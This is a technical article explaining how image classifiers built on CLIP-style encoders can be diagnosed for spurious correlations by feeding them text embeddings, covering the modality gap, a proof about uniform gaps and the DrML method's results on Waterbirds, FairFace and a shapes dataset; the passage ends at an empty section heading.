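# Diagnosing image classifiers from text embeddings alone

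## How an image classifier can be tested with sentences

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Developers normally test one by running it on labelled photographs and counting the mistakes. If the classifier is built on a certain kind of encoder, they can also test it with sentences. They write a sentence describing a photograph, the encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and the classifier receives that vector in place of the photograph. A few hundred sentences can cover gulls in forests, at sea and in bamboo without anyone having to find the pictures. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the results, mostly because they disagree about the geometry of the vectors.

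### Encoders that put pictures and sentences in one space

These encoders descend from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a list with the same number of entries (512 in one common small version). Each list is treated as a vector and scaled to length one to give an embedding, and image and text embeddings share a joint embedding space. The dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, so it serves as a similarity score, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

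Training proceeds in batches. Take N images with their N captions and compute the similarity of every image to every caption. For image i, with embedding xᵢ, the loss is

−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

where yⱼ is the embedding of caption j and τ, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how heavily near misses count. A second term does the same for each caption against all the images, and the total averages the two. This is a contrastive loss. It falls when an image's own caption beats the other captions in the batch, of which CLIP had 32,767. It does not ask for closeness as such: if all of an image's similarities dropped by the same amount, the fraction would stay exactly as it was. A photograph and its caption can therefore satisfy the loss while sitting some way apart.

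One of the two standard ways to get a classifier out of this is zero-shot classification, which needs no training images. The classifier embeds "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and picks the class whose embedding has the larger dot product with the image's embedding, so the text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. The wording of the sentence matters a fair amount, since averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded templates gained 3.5 points over a single template.

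The other classifier is a linear probe, made by freezing the image encoder, embedding a set of labelled training images, and fitting the weights to those embeddings. On most datasets the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points below a fully trained linear probe, which is a good reason to train one if labels are available. However, a probe learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, relevant or not.

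Either classifier is, in the end, one weight vector w per class. Its score for an input vector u is w·u, perhaps plus a constant, and nothing in that arithmetic checks whether u came from a photograph. Any vector of the right length will do. Feed in the embedding of "a photo of a gull in a forest" and out come a waterbird score and a landbird score. The first minus the second is the margin, and its sign decides the prediction. If the margin for this probe text is negative, the natural guess is that the classifier would also call a real gull in a real forest a landbird. (With a zero-shot classifier the weights are text embeddings too, so the probe compares one sentence with another and the image encoder plays no part at all.)

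### Error slices, and finding them with photographs

The gull in the forest comes from Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The link between background and class is a spurious correlation, which means that an irrelevant attribute goes with the class in the training data and a classifier learns to rely on it. An ordinary network trained to convergence on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the same training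 early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

A group like that is an error slice, a set of inputs that share describable attributes and on which the classifier's error rate is far higher than its overall rate. The threshold for "far higher" varies between papers; one benchmark discussed below used ten percentage points.

Three other datasets recur in this research. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes. In the usual hair-colour task, only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains 108,501 face photographs, balanced over seven race groups and labelled by race, gender and age. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) contains 232,400 real photographs of 80 categories. Each category appears in ten contexts shared by all categories, such as grass, water and dim light, and in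 ten of its own. Collecting these photographs required downloading over a million images.

The usual methods for finding error slices start from labelled photographs that the classifier has already classified. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) embeds the photographs with CLIP and fits a statistical model that groups images that lie close together and share a label and a prediction. It then searches a large list of phrases for the one whose text embedding best fits each group. In tests on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, spanning photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, Domino found the slice in only 36% of cases, though earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

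In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) fit a linear boundary for each class, in CLIP's embedding space, between the held-out images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the direction of failure, and the captions whose embeddings lie furthest along it describe the failure. They tested this on a classifier of old and young faces, trained on data in which age was correlated with gender. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors.

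Bias-to-Text, introduced by Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, works in the opposite order. It runs a captioning model over the misclassified images, extracts the common keywords, and keeps those whose text embeddings lie closer to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones. For Waterbirds this yields "forest" and "bamboo", which are more specific than the dataset's own label, "land". Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, first train a model to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, then cluster the validation images in that model's feature space, where the exceptions to the shortcut stand out. They report precision up to 35 points higher than earlier methods.

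Three of these methods (Domino, Jain's and Bias-to-Text) already match text embeddings against image embeddings, so they rely on the joint space to some degree. But they use it only to name an error, and rely on photographs to establish that the error exists.

Clustering can't reveal a classifier's trouble with waterbirds on land if the test set contains no such images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as a reason for testing with text alone. In one of its experiments, a classifier is trained only on orange triangles and green squares, and learns colour instead of shape. It then classifies only 6% of green triangles and 3% of orange squares correctly. Domino missed both errors when the test set was drawn like the training set, which contained neither combination, but found both when given images of every combination.

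Zhang and colleagues also fault Domino for missing pink triangles, whose colour was absent from training. That seems unfair, since the classifier got 98.6% of pink triangles right in their own results, leaving few errors for Domino to find.

Sentences take little effort to write compared with collecting images. For Waterbirds, the team combined 200 species names with four places to get 800 probe texts, before any rewording. Someone has to think of the places, though, and Yenamandra and colleagues object that this presupposes a complete list of suspect attributes, when the worst correlations may be ones nobody suspected. Zhang and colleagues had already granted that diagnosing a model, like testing software, takes some prior knowledge of the task, but they argue that a list of attributes is still much easier to get than the corresponding images. Both points seem right, since testing with text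 doesn't require pictures of a failure but still requires someone to imagine it.

### The modality gap

These tests assume that a sentence's embedding is a fair stand-in for the embedding of a matching photograph, but the two differ in where they lie in the embedding space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found the images and texts in separate regions, with no overlap. They called this separation the modality gap, a modality being a type of data such as image or text. They also found it in encoders for video, medical images and protein sequences.

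The gap between image and text embeddings can be measured in three ways. For a single pair, it is the image embedding minus the text embedding, g = x − y. For a class, it is the average image embedding of that class minus the average text embedding. For a whole dataset, it is the mean of all the image embeddings minus the mean of all the text embeddings. Liang and colleagues used this last version, and its length in CLIP was 0.82, in a space where every embedding has length one. Single pairs are further apart. Zhang and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.18 on the same collection of captioned photographs, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.3 between a photograph and its caption.

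Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. The first exists before training starts. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In one untrained image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so CLIP's two encoders start with two different cones.

The second cause is the contrastive loss, which fails to bring the cones together. The team moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, rescaled them to length one, and recomputed the loss at each step. At CLIP's own temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest where the embeddings already were, and closing the gap raised it. At higher temperatures this increase faded. To separate the two causes, the team trained small models from scratch. With ordinary random weights, the gap went from 1.19 to 1.30 during training.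 When they rotated the text embeddings onto the images before training, the gap started at 0.04 and grew to 0.75, which is 57% of the final gap with ordinary weights. These models used batches of 64, compared with CLIP's 32,768, so the exact split between the causes may not carry over to CLIP.

Later work disputes this explanation of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a setting in which a gap appears even without the previously suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that carry less information than the images, and notes that most of the evidence comes from small numbers of pairs. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) cites experiments in which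 initialisation is not the cause. It is also unclear whether removing the gap is desirable. Liang and colleagues got slightly better accuracy on some tasks by widening it, and *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) lists several studies in which shrinking it did not reliably help.

The modality gap persists in newer encoders. Researchers still widely use the original CLIP, alongside OpenCLIP, an open reproduction, and Google's SigLIP family. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) train the encoder to classify each image–text pair separately as matching or not, instead of comparing captions against each other, and add captioning and other objectives. At matched size and resolution, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 78.2%, against 68.3% for CLIP, and the largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026)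 measures the modality gap in all three families, including SigLIP 2.

For testing a classifier, the direction of the gap and how much it varies matter more than its cause. Let x be the embedding of a photograph, y the embedding of a sentence that describes it, and g = x − y the gap between them. For a classifier with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the margin on the photograph minus the margin on the sentence is (w₁ − w₂)·g, so the gap changes the margin only to the extent that it points along the direction that separates the classes. Zhang and colleagues hold that g is close to a constant and that a trained classifier ignores it, so sentences can replace photographs with little loss. But if the offset between captions and photographs were different for forests than for the sea, part of the classifier's apparent trouble with forests would come from the encoder, and ranking contexts by their scores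 on text could identify the wrong one as the classifier's weakness.

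## The argument that a uniform gap does no harm

Zhang and colleagues hold that a trained classifier puts almost no weight on the direction of the gap. If so, it gives a photograph and its caption nearly the same scores, a property they call cross-modal transferability. Let h be a classifier trained on image embeddings, and let x and y be the embeddings of a photograph and its caption. The classifier transfers if the average of D(h(x), h(y)) over all pairs is close to zero, where D measures how much two predictions differ. In the simplest version, D is 1 when the predicted classes differ and 0 when they agree.

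This definition does not use the true label. A classifier that labels both an image of a gull in a forest and the sentence describing it "landbird" transfers perfectly. Testers need this because the sentence then exposes a real mistake.

### Why training would leave no weight on the gap

The intuition is that if every photograph has the same coordinate along the gap, that coordinate can't help to tell one class from another. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a proposition about a linear classifier that multiplies an embedding u by a matrix W, with one row of weights per class and no added constant. They assume the following:

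- A single vector g separates every photograph from its caption, so x − y = g for all pairs.
- The gap is at right angles to the spread of the image embeddings, which means that g·x is the same number for every photograph.
- Apart from their component along g, the image embeddings average to zero.
- Training finds the W that minimises the average squared error plus λ‖W‖², a penalty on large weights, with λ above zero. The target t for a photograph has a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, minus the average of these vectors over the training set, so the targets also average to zero.

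The conclusion is that Wx = Wy for every pair. The proof takes five steps.

1. Write each image embedding as x = p + ag, where p is at right angles to g. The number a is the same for every photograph, because g·x is.
2. The scores are then Wx = Wp + aWg. Expanding the average squared error gives avg‖Wp − t‖² + 2a(Wg)·avg(Wp − t) + a²‖Wg‖².
3. Both p and t average to zero, so the middle term vanishes and leaves avg‖Wp − t‖² + a²‖Wg‖².
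4. The term avg‖Wp − t‖² depends only on how W acts at right angles to g. Deleting the component of W along g therefore leaves that term alone, while it cuts a²‖Wg‖² to zero and also reduces the penalty. Any W with Wg ≠ 0 can be improved in this way, so it isn't the minimum.
5. Hence Wg = 0, and Wx = W(y + g) = Wy.

For embeddings of length one, the right-angle assumption follows from the assumption that a single gap vector g fits all pairs. If x and x − g both have length one, then 1 − 2g·x + ‖g‖² = 1, so g·x = ‖g‖²/2 for every photograph. The single gap vector is therefore the more restrictive assumption.

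Zhang and colleagues checked this on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs labelled for 80 kinds of object. The average gaps for each class had almost the same length (0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.04) and almost the same direction (an average cosine of 0.94 with the overall gap). The gaps for single pairs were less uniform. Their average cosine with the overall gap was 0.70, so only about half of the squared length of a typical pair's gap lies along the common direction. These measurements don't establish whether the other half cancels out within a particular context.

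The proposition also describes different training from that used in the experiments. The team used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, for 25 epochs at a fixed learning rate, and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. They don't appear to have used squared error either, at least on MS-COCO, where an untrained classifier had a loss of 0.694. That is almost exactly the logistic loss from predicting a probability of 50% (ln 2, or 0.693).

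A coordinate that is the same for every photograph works like a constant input. If a classifier needs a constant, for instance because one class is much more common than another, ordinary gradient descent will build up part of that constant as weight along the gap. That part changes when a caption replaces the photograph. The guarantee does not cover the experiments exactly, so the amount of weight that remains on the gap has to be measured.

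Zhang and colleagues also sketch an argument that doesn't assume a uniform gap. With a simplified contrastive loss and an encoder of unlimited dimension, training makes the dot product of an image and a text equal to the probability that the two occur as a pair. A classifier can then score a text by adding up its dot products with all the images of a class. This sum measures how often the text accompanies that class, and a classifier that uses it gets every text right. The argument helps explain why boundaries learned from images work on text at all, but it doesn't cover mistakes that images and text share.

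### An example with three coordinates

Suppose that embeddings have only three coordinates, for the bird, the background and the gap, and are not scaled to length one. A positive bird coordinate means a waterbird, a positive background coordinate means water, and a positive margin means that the classifier predicts "waterbird". The classifier has weights of 2 for the bird, 2.5 for the background and 0 for the gap, so it relies too heavily on the background.

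A waterbird on land, at (0.5, −0.5), has a margin of 2 × 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the classifier gets it wrong. A waterbird on water, at (0.5, 0.5), has a margin of 2.25. These margins are the same for sentences and photographs, however large the gap, because the classifier gives the gap no weight.

If the photographs lie 0.9 above the sentences on the gap coordinate, and the classifier gives that coordinate a weight of 0.4, every photograph's margin is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 higher than that of its sentence.

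| Scene | Bird | Background | Margin on the sentence | Margin on the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.61 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 (wrong) | 0.11 (right) |
| Landbird on water | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 (wrong) | 0.61 (wrong) |
| Landbird beside a pond | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.25 (right) | 0.11 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.25 (right) | −1.89 (right) |

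The classifier gets the sentence about a waterbird on land wrong but the matching photographs right, and it does the reverse for a landbird at the pond. A tester who counted mistakes on sentences would therefore think the classifier worse on waterbirds than it is, and better on landbirds.

The order of backgrounds within each class does not change, however. Land is still the harder background for waterbirds and water for landbirds, and the difference in margin between two backgrounds is the same in both columns. A uniform gap therefore does no harm to a tester who only ranks contexts within a class, even if the classifier puts weight on it, but it can do considerable harm to a tester who wants error rates or compares one class with another.

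A shift of this kind can be large in real encoders. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) subtracted a fixed offset along the gap from every image embedding before zero-shot classification, and showed that this is exactly equivalent to adding a constant to each class's score. Over 15 combinations of encoder and dataset, it changed 27% of the predictions. Average accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because 7.8% of the images went from right to wrong while 5.8% went from wrong to right, and the other changed predictions moved from one wrong class to another. A linear probe may well put less weight on the gap, because its weights are fitted to photographs and those of these zero-shot classifiers were not.

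### Removing the gap by mean-centring

Zhang and colleagues propose subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding before training, and the average text embedding from every sentence embedding before testing. If the same vector separates every pair, this mean-centring removes the gap completely. In the example, the gap coordinate becomes zero for both sentences and photographs, so its weight of 0.4 contributes nothing to the classifier's output.

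But the two averages need to describe the same mixture of scenes. Suppose three quarters of the training photographs show landbirds on land and the rest show waterbirds on water, while the probe texts cover all four combinations equally. The photographs then average −0.25 on both the bird and the background coordinate, and the texts average zero. Centring would raise every photograph by 0.25 on both coordinates relative to its sentence, which adds 1.125 to the margin, three times the shift it was meant to remove. This would also leave the order within each class unchanged. A tester who wants error rates could avoid the problem by taking the text average over captions of the training photographs, or by weighting the probe texts to match them.

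Centring doesn't always improve zero-shot classification either. It raised average accuracy by 2.5 points in Sharma and Saxena's tests, but *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* reports changes ranging from −4.2 points on a dataset of flowers to +4.1 on one of satellite images, using prompts written for each dataset. Centring also leaves some differences between the modalities. Sharma and Saxena could still tell the distributions of images and texts apart afterwards in 21 of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset.

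Researchers have nevertheless adopted the technique for other tasks in which text has to replace images. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) trains a decoder on one modality and applies it to the other. It centres the embeddings, then adds random noise during training because matching pairs still differ after centring. *TextME* (2026) estimates the averages from unpaired samples, trains only on centred text descriptions, and then applies the result to other modalities.

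### How well real classifiers transfer

The main test used MS-COCO, with 118,000 photographs for training and 5,000 for evaluation, each paired with one of its captions. The classifier had to decide which of 80 kinds of object were present. Zhang and colleagues scored it by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each kind of object and then averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

| Classifier trained on photographs | Macro F1 on photographs | Macro F1 on captions | Agreement between the two |
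|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random weights | 0.04 | 0.04 | 86.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.68 | 0.54 | 96.4% |
| Linear probe, mean-centred | 0.68 | 0.62 | 98.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.72 | 0.61 | 97.9% |
| Small neural network, mean-centred | 0.71 | 0.64 | 98.1% |

A probe trained only on photographs still recognises most of what captions describe, but its score falls from 0.68 on photographs to 0.54 on captions, a sizeable drop. Objects missing from the captions explain little of this loss, because a linear probe trained and tested on captions reached 0.66. Centring recovers a little over half of the loss. That part is consistent with a uniform gap on which the probe had put some weight, contrary to the proposition. The rest must come from something that differs between pairs or between classes.

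The agreement figures look better than they are because most photographs show only a few of the 80 objects. Two predictions can easily agree that dozens of objects are absent, and even random weights reach 86%. An agreement of 96.4% means that, on average, nearly three of the 80 labels change when the caption replaces the photograph. With centring, a little over one label changes.

On ImageNet, the team trained a linear probe on 40,000 photographs and tested it on 10,000 others and on 16,000 prompts made from the class names and CLIP's 80 templates. Accuracy was 71% on the photographs and 85% on the prompts. With centring, it was 70% and 88%. The prompts are easier to classify because a prompt such as "a photo of a goldfish" names the answer and has no awkward angle or second object in the frame. The 14-point gap without centring means that the classifier makes many mistakes on photographs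 that these prompts don't reproduce. The test shows that boundaries learned from photographs put class names on the right side, which is necessary for diagnosis but far from sufficient.

Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. A probe trained on the prompts scored 99.7% on held-out prompts but only 49.5% on photographs, and centring added just one point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the prompts being too uniform for a probe to learn good boundaries from them. On MS-COCO, where people wrote the captions, the caption-trained probe's score fell less, from 0.66 on captions to 0.48 on photographs.

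### Why training might produce a uniform gap

So far, the uniform gap is only an observation about existing encoders. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one by following gradient descent from the two tight, separate clusters that Liang and colleagues had found in untrained encoders. The paper also confirms this starting point over 50 random initialisations of CLIP.

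For each image, the contrastive loss gives every caption a share, with larger shares for closer captions and all the shares summing to one. The gradient pulls a caption towards its own image and pushes it away from images in general, and the push grows with S, the caption's total share across all images. The average of S is one. If a caption is slightly nearer to the images than the others are, its S is above one, so the push is stronger than the pull and the caption moves away from them, while a caption slightly further away has S below one and moves closer. The first theorem proves that this levelling dominates the gradient when the clusters are tight compared with the distance between them, so training begins by flattening each cluster along the gap.

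The second theorem starts from flat clusters, in which all images share one coordinate along some direction and all captions share another. It assumes that S equals one for every image and caption throughout training. The pull and the push along that direction are then equal, so the separation never changes. In the other directions, training continues to align each image with its caption. Training converges to a state in which the same vector separates every pair and is perpendicular to both clusters. This is very nearly what the proposition of Zhang and colleagues assumes.

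The assumption about S is the weak point. In the team's simulations, it held approximately late in training but not at the start, and the gap closed at temperatures of 1 or more, far above CLIP's. The end state is also idealised, because a photograph and its caption must coincide in every direction except the gap. In CLIP, they differ about as much in the other directions as along the gap. The theorems make it plausible that the gap has a large uniform part, but they give no reason to think the rest is small.

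Rival theories disagree more about the cause of the gap than about its shape. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* attributes the gap to dimension collapse, in which each modality occupies only some of the dimensions. Chowers and colleagues counter with simulations in which a gap persists without collapse, and others in which complete collapse leaves no gap. However, the collapse theory also predicts that the centres of the two modalities end up at right angles to the subspace they share.

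*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* describes two image encoders that started with identical weights and learned from handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, they drifted 0.75 apart. This is harder to reconcile with the simulations by Chowers and colleagues, in which a gap that started at zero stayed there, and it means that separate starting clusters can't fully explain the gap.

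*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) studies the sigmoid loss that the SigLIP encoders use. It proves that if every matching pair has a positive dot product and every mismatched pair has a negative one, a flat boundary separates all the embeddings of one modality from nearly all those of the other. This guarantees a gap between the modalities, but the gap need not be uniform.

Chowers and colleagues also conclude that the gap makes predictions more fragile. They define robustness as the chance that an image keeps the same nearest caption after random noise is added to the caption embeddings. If the gap is at right angles to the captions, moving the images towards the captions leaves the margin between any two captions unchanged but reduces the effect of the noise, which is proportional to the image's distance from the average caption. Closing the gap should therefore increase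 robustness without reducing accuracy.

The real gap isn't exactly at right angles to the captions, so the team first removes the part that lies within the captions' spread, then shifts the captions by the remainder. In tests of zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about images on several encoders, robustness to random noise rose steadily as the gap closed, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same. Accuracy on reworded answers also rose, even though the theory does not cover the kind of noise that rewording produces. This is relevant to writing probe texts because changing the caption template alone can lower these models' accuracy by more than six points.

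The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence for a harmless gap than it appears. Once the team has removed the part of the gap that lies within the captions' spread, the shift changes every caption's distance from an image by the same amount, so no prediction can change. When Sharma and Saxena skipped that step, more than a quarter of their predictions changed. A looser version of the method, which closes more of the gap by also moving along directions in which the captions vary only slightly, is more informative. It lowered accuracy by less than one point and raised robustness by about ten, which suggests that much of the gap carries little information about class.

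## Ranking contexts by the classifier's score on sentences

A classifier can make similar predictions on captions and photographs on average, yet its results on captions can still point to the wrong weaknesses, because an error slice is often a small share of the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested separately whether sentences can identify the contexts in which a classifier does badly. Their method, DrML (Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language), scores each context from sentences alone, sorts the contexts from worst to best, and then retrains the classifier on more sentences.

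### From attributes to a ranked list

On Waterbirds, the procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the attributes to vary. Zhang and colleagues used the dataset's 200 bird species and four places: ocean, natural lake, bamboo forest and broadleaf forest.
2. Combine them into probe texts of the form "a photo of a [species] in the [place]". The species also supplies the correct answer. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the species that count as waterbirds, including gulls, pelicans, mallards and grebes, and all the others are landbirds.
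3. Rewrite each of the 800 probe texts with CLIP's 80 templates, which makes 64,000 sentences. The templates include "a blurry photo of", "a doodle of" and even "the origami".
4. Embed each sentence, give the embedding to the classifier, and record the probability that it assigns to the correct class. With two classes and a margin m in favour of the correct one, this probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of zero gives 0.5, and a margin of −0.7 gives about 0.33.
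5. Average the probabilities over all sentences about the same species and place, and sort the results. Each combination is a slice. The tester can then merge similar slices into larger ones, such as all waterbirds on land.

The team did the same on two other datasets. On FairFace, the classifier predicts gender. Combining seven race groups, nine age groups and two genders gives 126 probe texts. To create a weakness, the team drew the training photographs in proportions taken from the population of Montana, so only roughly 50 of about 17,000 (0.3%) showed Black people. The third dataset contains the coloured triangles and squares on which the classifier learned colour instead of shape. Its six colours, three sizes and two shapes give 36 probe texts. All the classifiers used the same small version of CLIP.

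In each case, the attributes came from the dataset's own records. Zhang and colleagues point out that they didn't hand-pick them, but such a list was bound to include the attribute that caused the problem. These experiments therefore test how good the scores are, but not whether a developer would have thought to include an attribute such as bamboo.

### The influence of a single attribute

A ranked list doesn't separate the effect of the place from the effect of the species. For this, DrML uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Let A be the set of attributes, and let p(F) be the average probability of a class over sentences that mention the attributes in F. The influence of attribute a on that class is

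s(a) = Σ [ |F|! (|A| − |F| − 1)! / |A|! ] × [ p(F with a added) − p(F) ]

where the sum runs over every subset F of A that leaves out a, and |F| is the number of attributes in F. The second bracket is the change in probability when the sentence also mentions a. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the attributes in which exactly those in F come before a.

Take just two attributes, "gull" and "ocean", and suppose that a classifier gives these probabilities of "waterbird":

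| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| A photo of a bird | 0.40 |
| A photo of a gull | 0.70 |
| A photo of a bird on the ocean | 0.75 |
| A photo of a gull on the ocean | 0.95 |

Both weights are 1/2, so the influence of "ocean" is ½(0.75 − 0.40) + ½(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.30, and the influence of "gull" is ½(0.70 − 0.40) + ½(0.95 − 0.75) = 0.25. A classifier with these scores relies more on the sea than on the bird. The two influences add up to 0.55, which is the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.95.

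With 204 attributes, the full sum has too many terms to compute, and many of them would combine incompatible attributes, such as two different locations for the same bird. The paper illustrates the method with a much simpler calculation, which compares "a photo of [species] on the ocean" with "a photo of [species]" and averages the difference over species. The published figures probably come from this simpler kind of calculation.

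For the Waterbirds classifier, "ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 and "natural lake" raised it by 0.07, while "broadleaf forest" lowered it by 0.15 and "bamboo forest" by 0.19. For the shape classifier, "orange" raised the probability of "triangle" by 0.37 and "green" lowered it by 0.33. For the FairFace classifier, no attribute changed the probability of "female" by more than 0.023, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had learned no obvious spurious correlation.

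The signs are right for Waterbirds and for the two training colours, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the same influences measured on photographs. They could have done so for Waterbirds, which has birds in all four places. Those measurements could show, for instance, whether the ocean matters four times as much as a lake or whether CLIP's text encoder only treats the two words differently.

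### How closely the rankings match

To check the slice scores, the team compared each slice's score on text with the classifier's accuracy on photographs that had the same attributes. The main measure was the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

They also tried the natural alternative of turning each description into pictures with a text-to-image model and testing the classifier on those. The table gives the Spearman correlation for each approach. A "plain text" is a bare list such as "gull, ocean", and a "fluent" one is a phrase such as "a photo of a gull in the ocean".

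| Used in place of real photographs | Waterbirds | FairFace | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generated image per slice | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 20 generated images per slice | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| One plain text, scored right or wrong | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| One plain text, scored by probability | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| One fluent text, scored by probability | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Fluent texts in 80 templates, scored by probability | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

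Scoring slices by probability helps on all three datasets because it breaks ties. The classifier gets a single text either right or wrong, so counting only mistakes gives every slice a score of 0 or 1 and leaves most of the list tied. The probability also distinguishes a narrow mistake from a bad one.

Wording made the largest difference on FairFace. A plain text for each slice gave a correlation of 0.08 when scored right or wrong and 0.21 when scored by probability. Putting nearly the same words into a fluent phrase raised the correlation to 0.57. The fluent version changed almost nothing on the shapes, where it only drops the commas. The 80 templates did not improve the rank correlations, but they raised the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, from 0.76 to 0.79 on the shapes and by less elsewhere.

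Zhang and colleagues needed photographs to find out which wording worked, which is awkward for a method meant to work without them. A tester who has no photographs should probably write probe texts that resemble captions, since CLIP learned from captions. But the tester can't tell from the text scores alone whether a wording is closer to the 0.57 or to the 0.21.

Sentences did better than generated pictures on all three datasets, and a single fluent text beat 20 pictures. Many of the pictures were wrong. One bird had lobster claws for a head, some pictures meant to show a face showed none or several, and the prompt "red square" produced the landmark in Moscow. Generating the pictures also took thousands of times more computation. However, the image generator dates from 2022, so this comparison is weak evidence of how text would compare with pictures from a current model.

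### Predicted and actual accuracy

After ranking the slices, the team merged them into larger groups and set the score on text beside the accuracy on photographs.

| Group | Score on text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | |
| Waterbird on land | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Landbird on water | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Landbird on land | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **FairFace** | | |
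| Black | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Indian | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Asian | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| White | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| **Shapes** | | |
| Green triangle | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Orange square | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Pink triangle | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Red triangle | 0.57 | 1.00 |

On Waterbirds, the classifier's scores on sentences rank the four groups correctly, and each score is within about five points of the accuracy on photographs. The near-perfect match for waterbirds on land is partly luck. The validation set has only 133 such photographs, according to *Improving Robustness to Subpopulation Shifts with Group-Aware Priors* (2024), and the classifier got 43 of them right. With so few photographs, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about four points either way.

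FairFace is a weaker test because accuracy varies by only six points across the four race groups in the table. The text scores correctly place Black faces as the hardest group, but the classifier still gets 90% of them right. By the earlier ten-point threshold, there is hardly an error slice to find.

Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles among the errors their method "correctly identified", but the classifier gets 99% of them right, so this is a false alarm. Red triangles are nearly as bad. They don't claim these as an error the method found, but a tester with no images who had accepted a score of 0.50 would have had little reason to dismiss the red triangles' 0.57.

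Part of the problem is that the two columns seem to measure different things. The paper describes the text scores as predicted accuracy, but its preferred method averages the probability of the correct class. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 for every pink triangle would score 0.55 and still get all of them right. Low confidence on an unfamiliar colour is worth knowing about, but it isn't an error. The mismatch can also make a failing group look better than it is, as with the orange squares, which score 0.30 on text and 0.03 on images.

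The table omits pink squares, so it is hard to tell why the classifier does so well on pink triangles. It may have recognised the shape, or it may have treated pink as a kind of orange and called everything pink a triangle. In the second case, pink squares would be a serious error slice, but that would contradict the influence scores, in which "pink" makes "triangle" less likely by 0.12.

Even so, the text scores rank the shapes almost correctly. The two real failures have the two lowest scores, but in reverse order. It is hard to decide where to stop reading down the list, because nothing in the scores marks a boundary between 0.30 and 0.50.

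### What correlations of this size are worth

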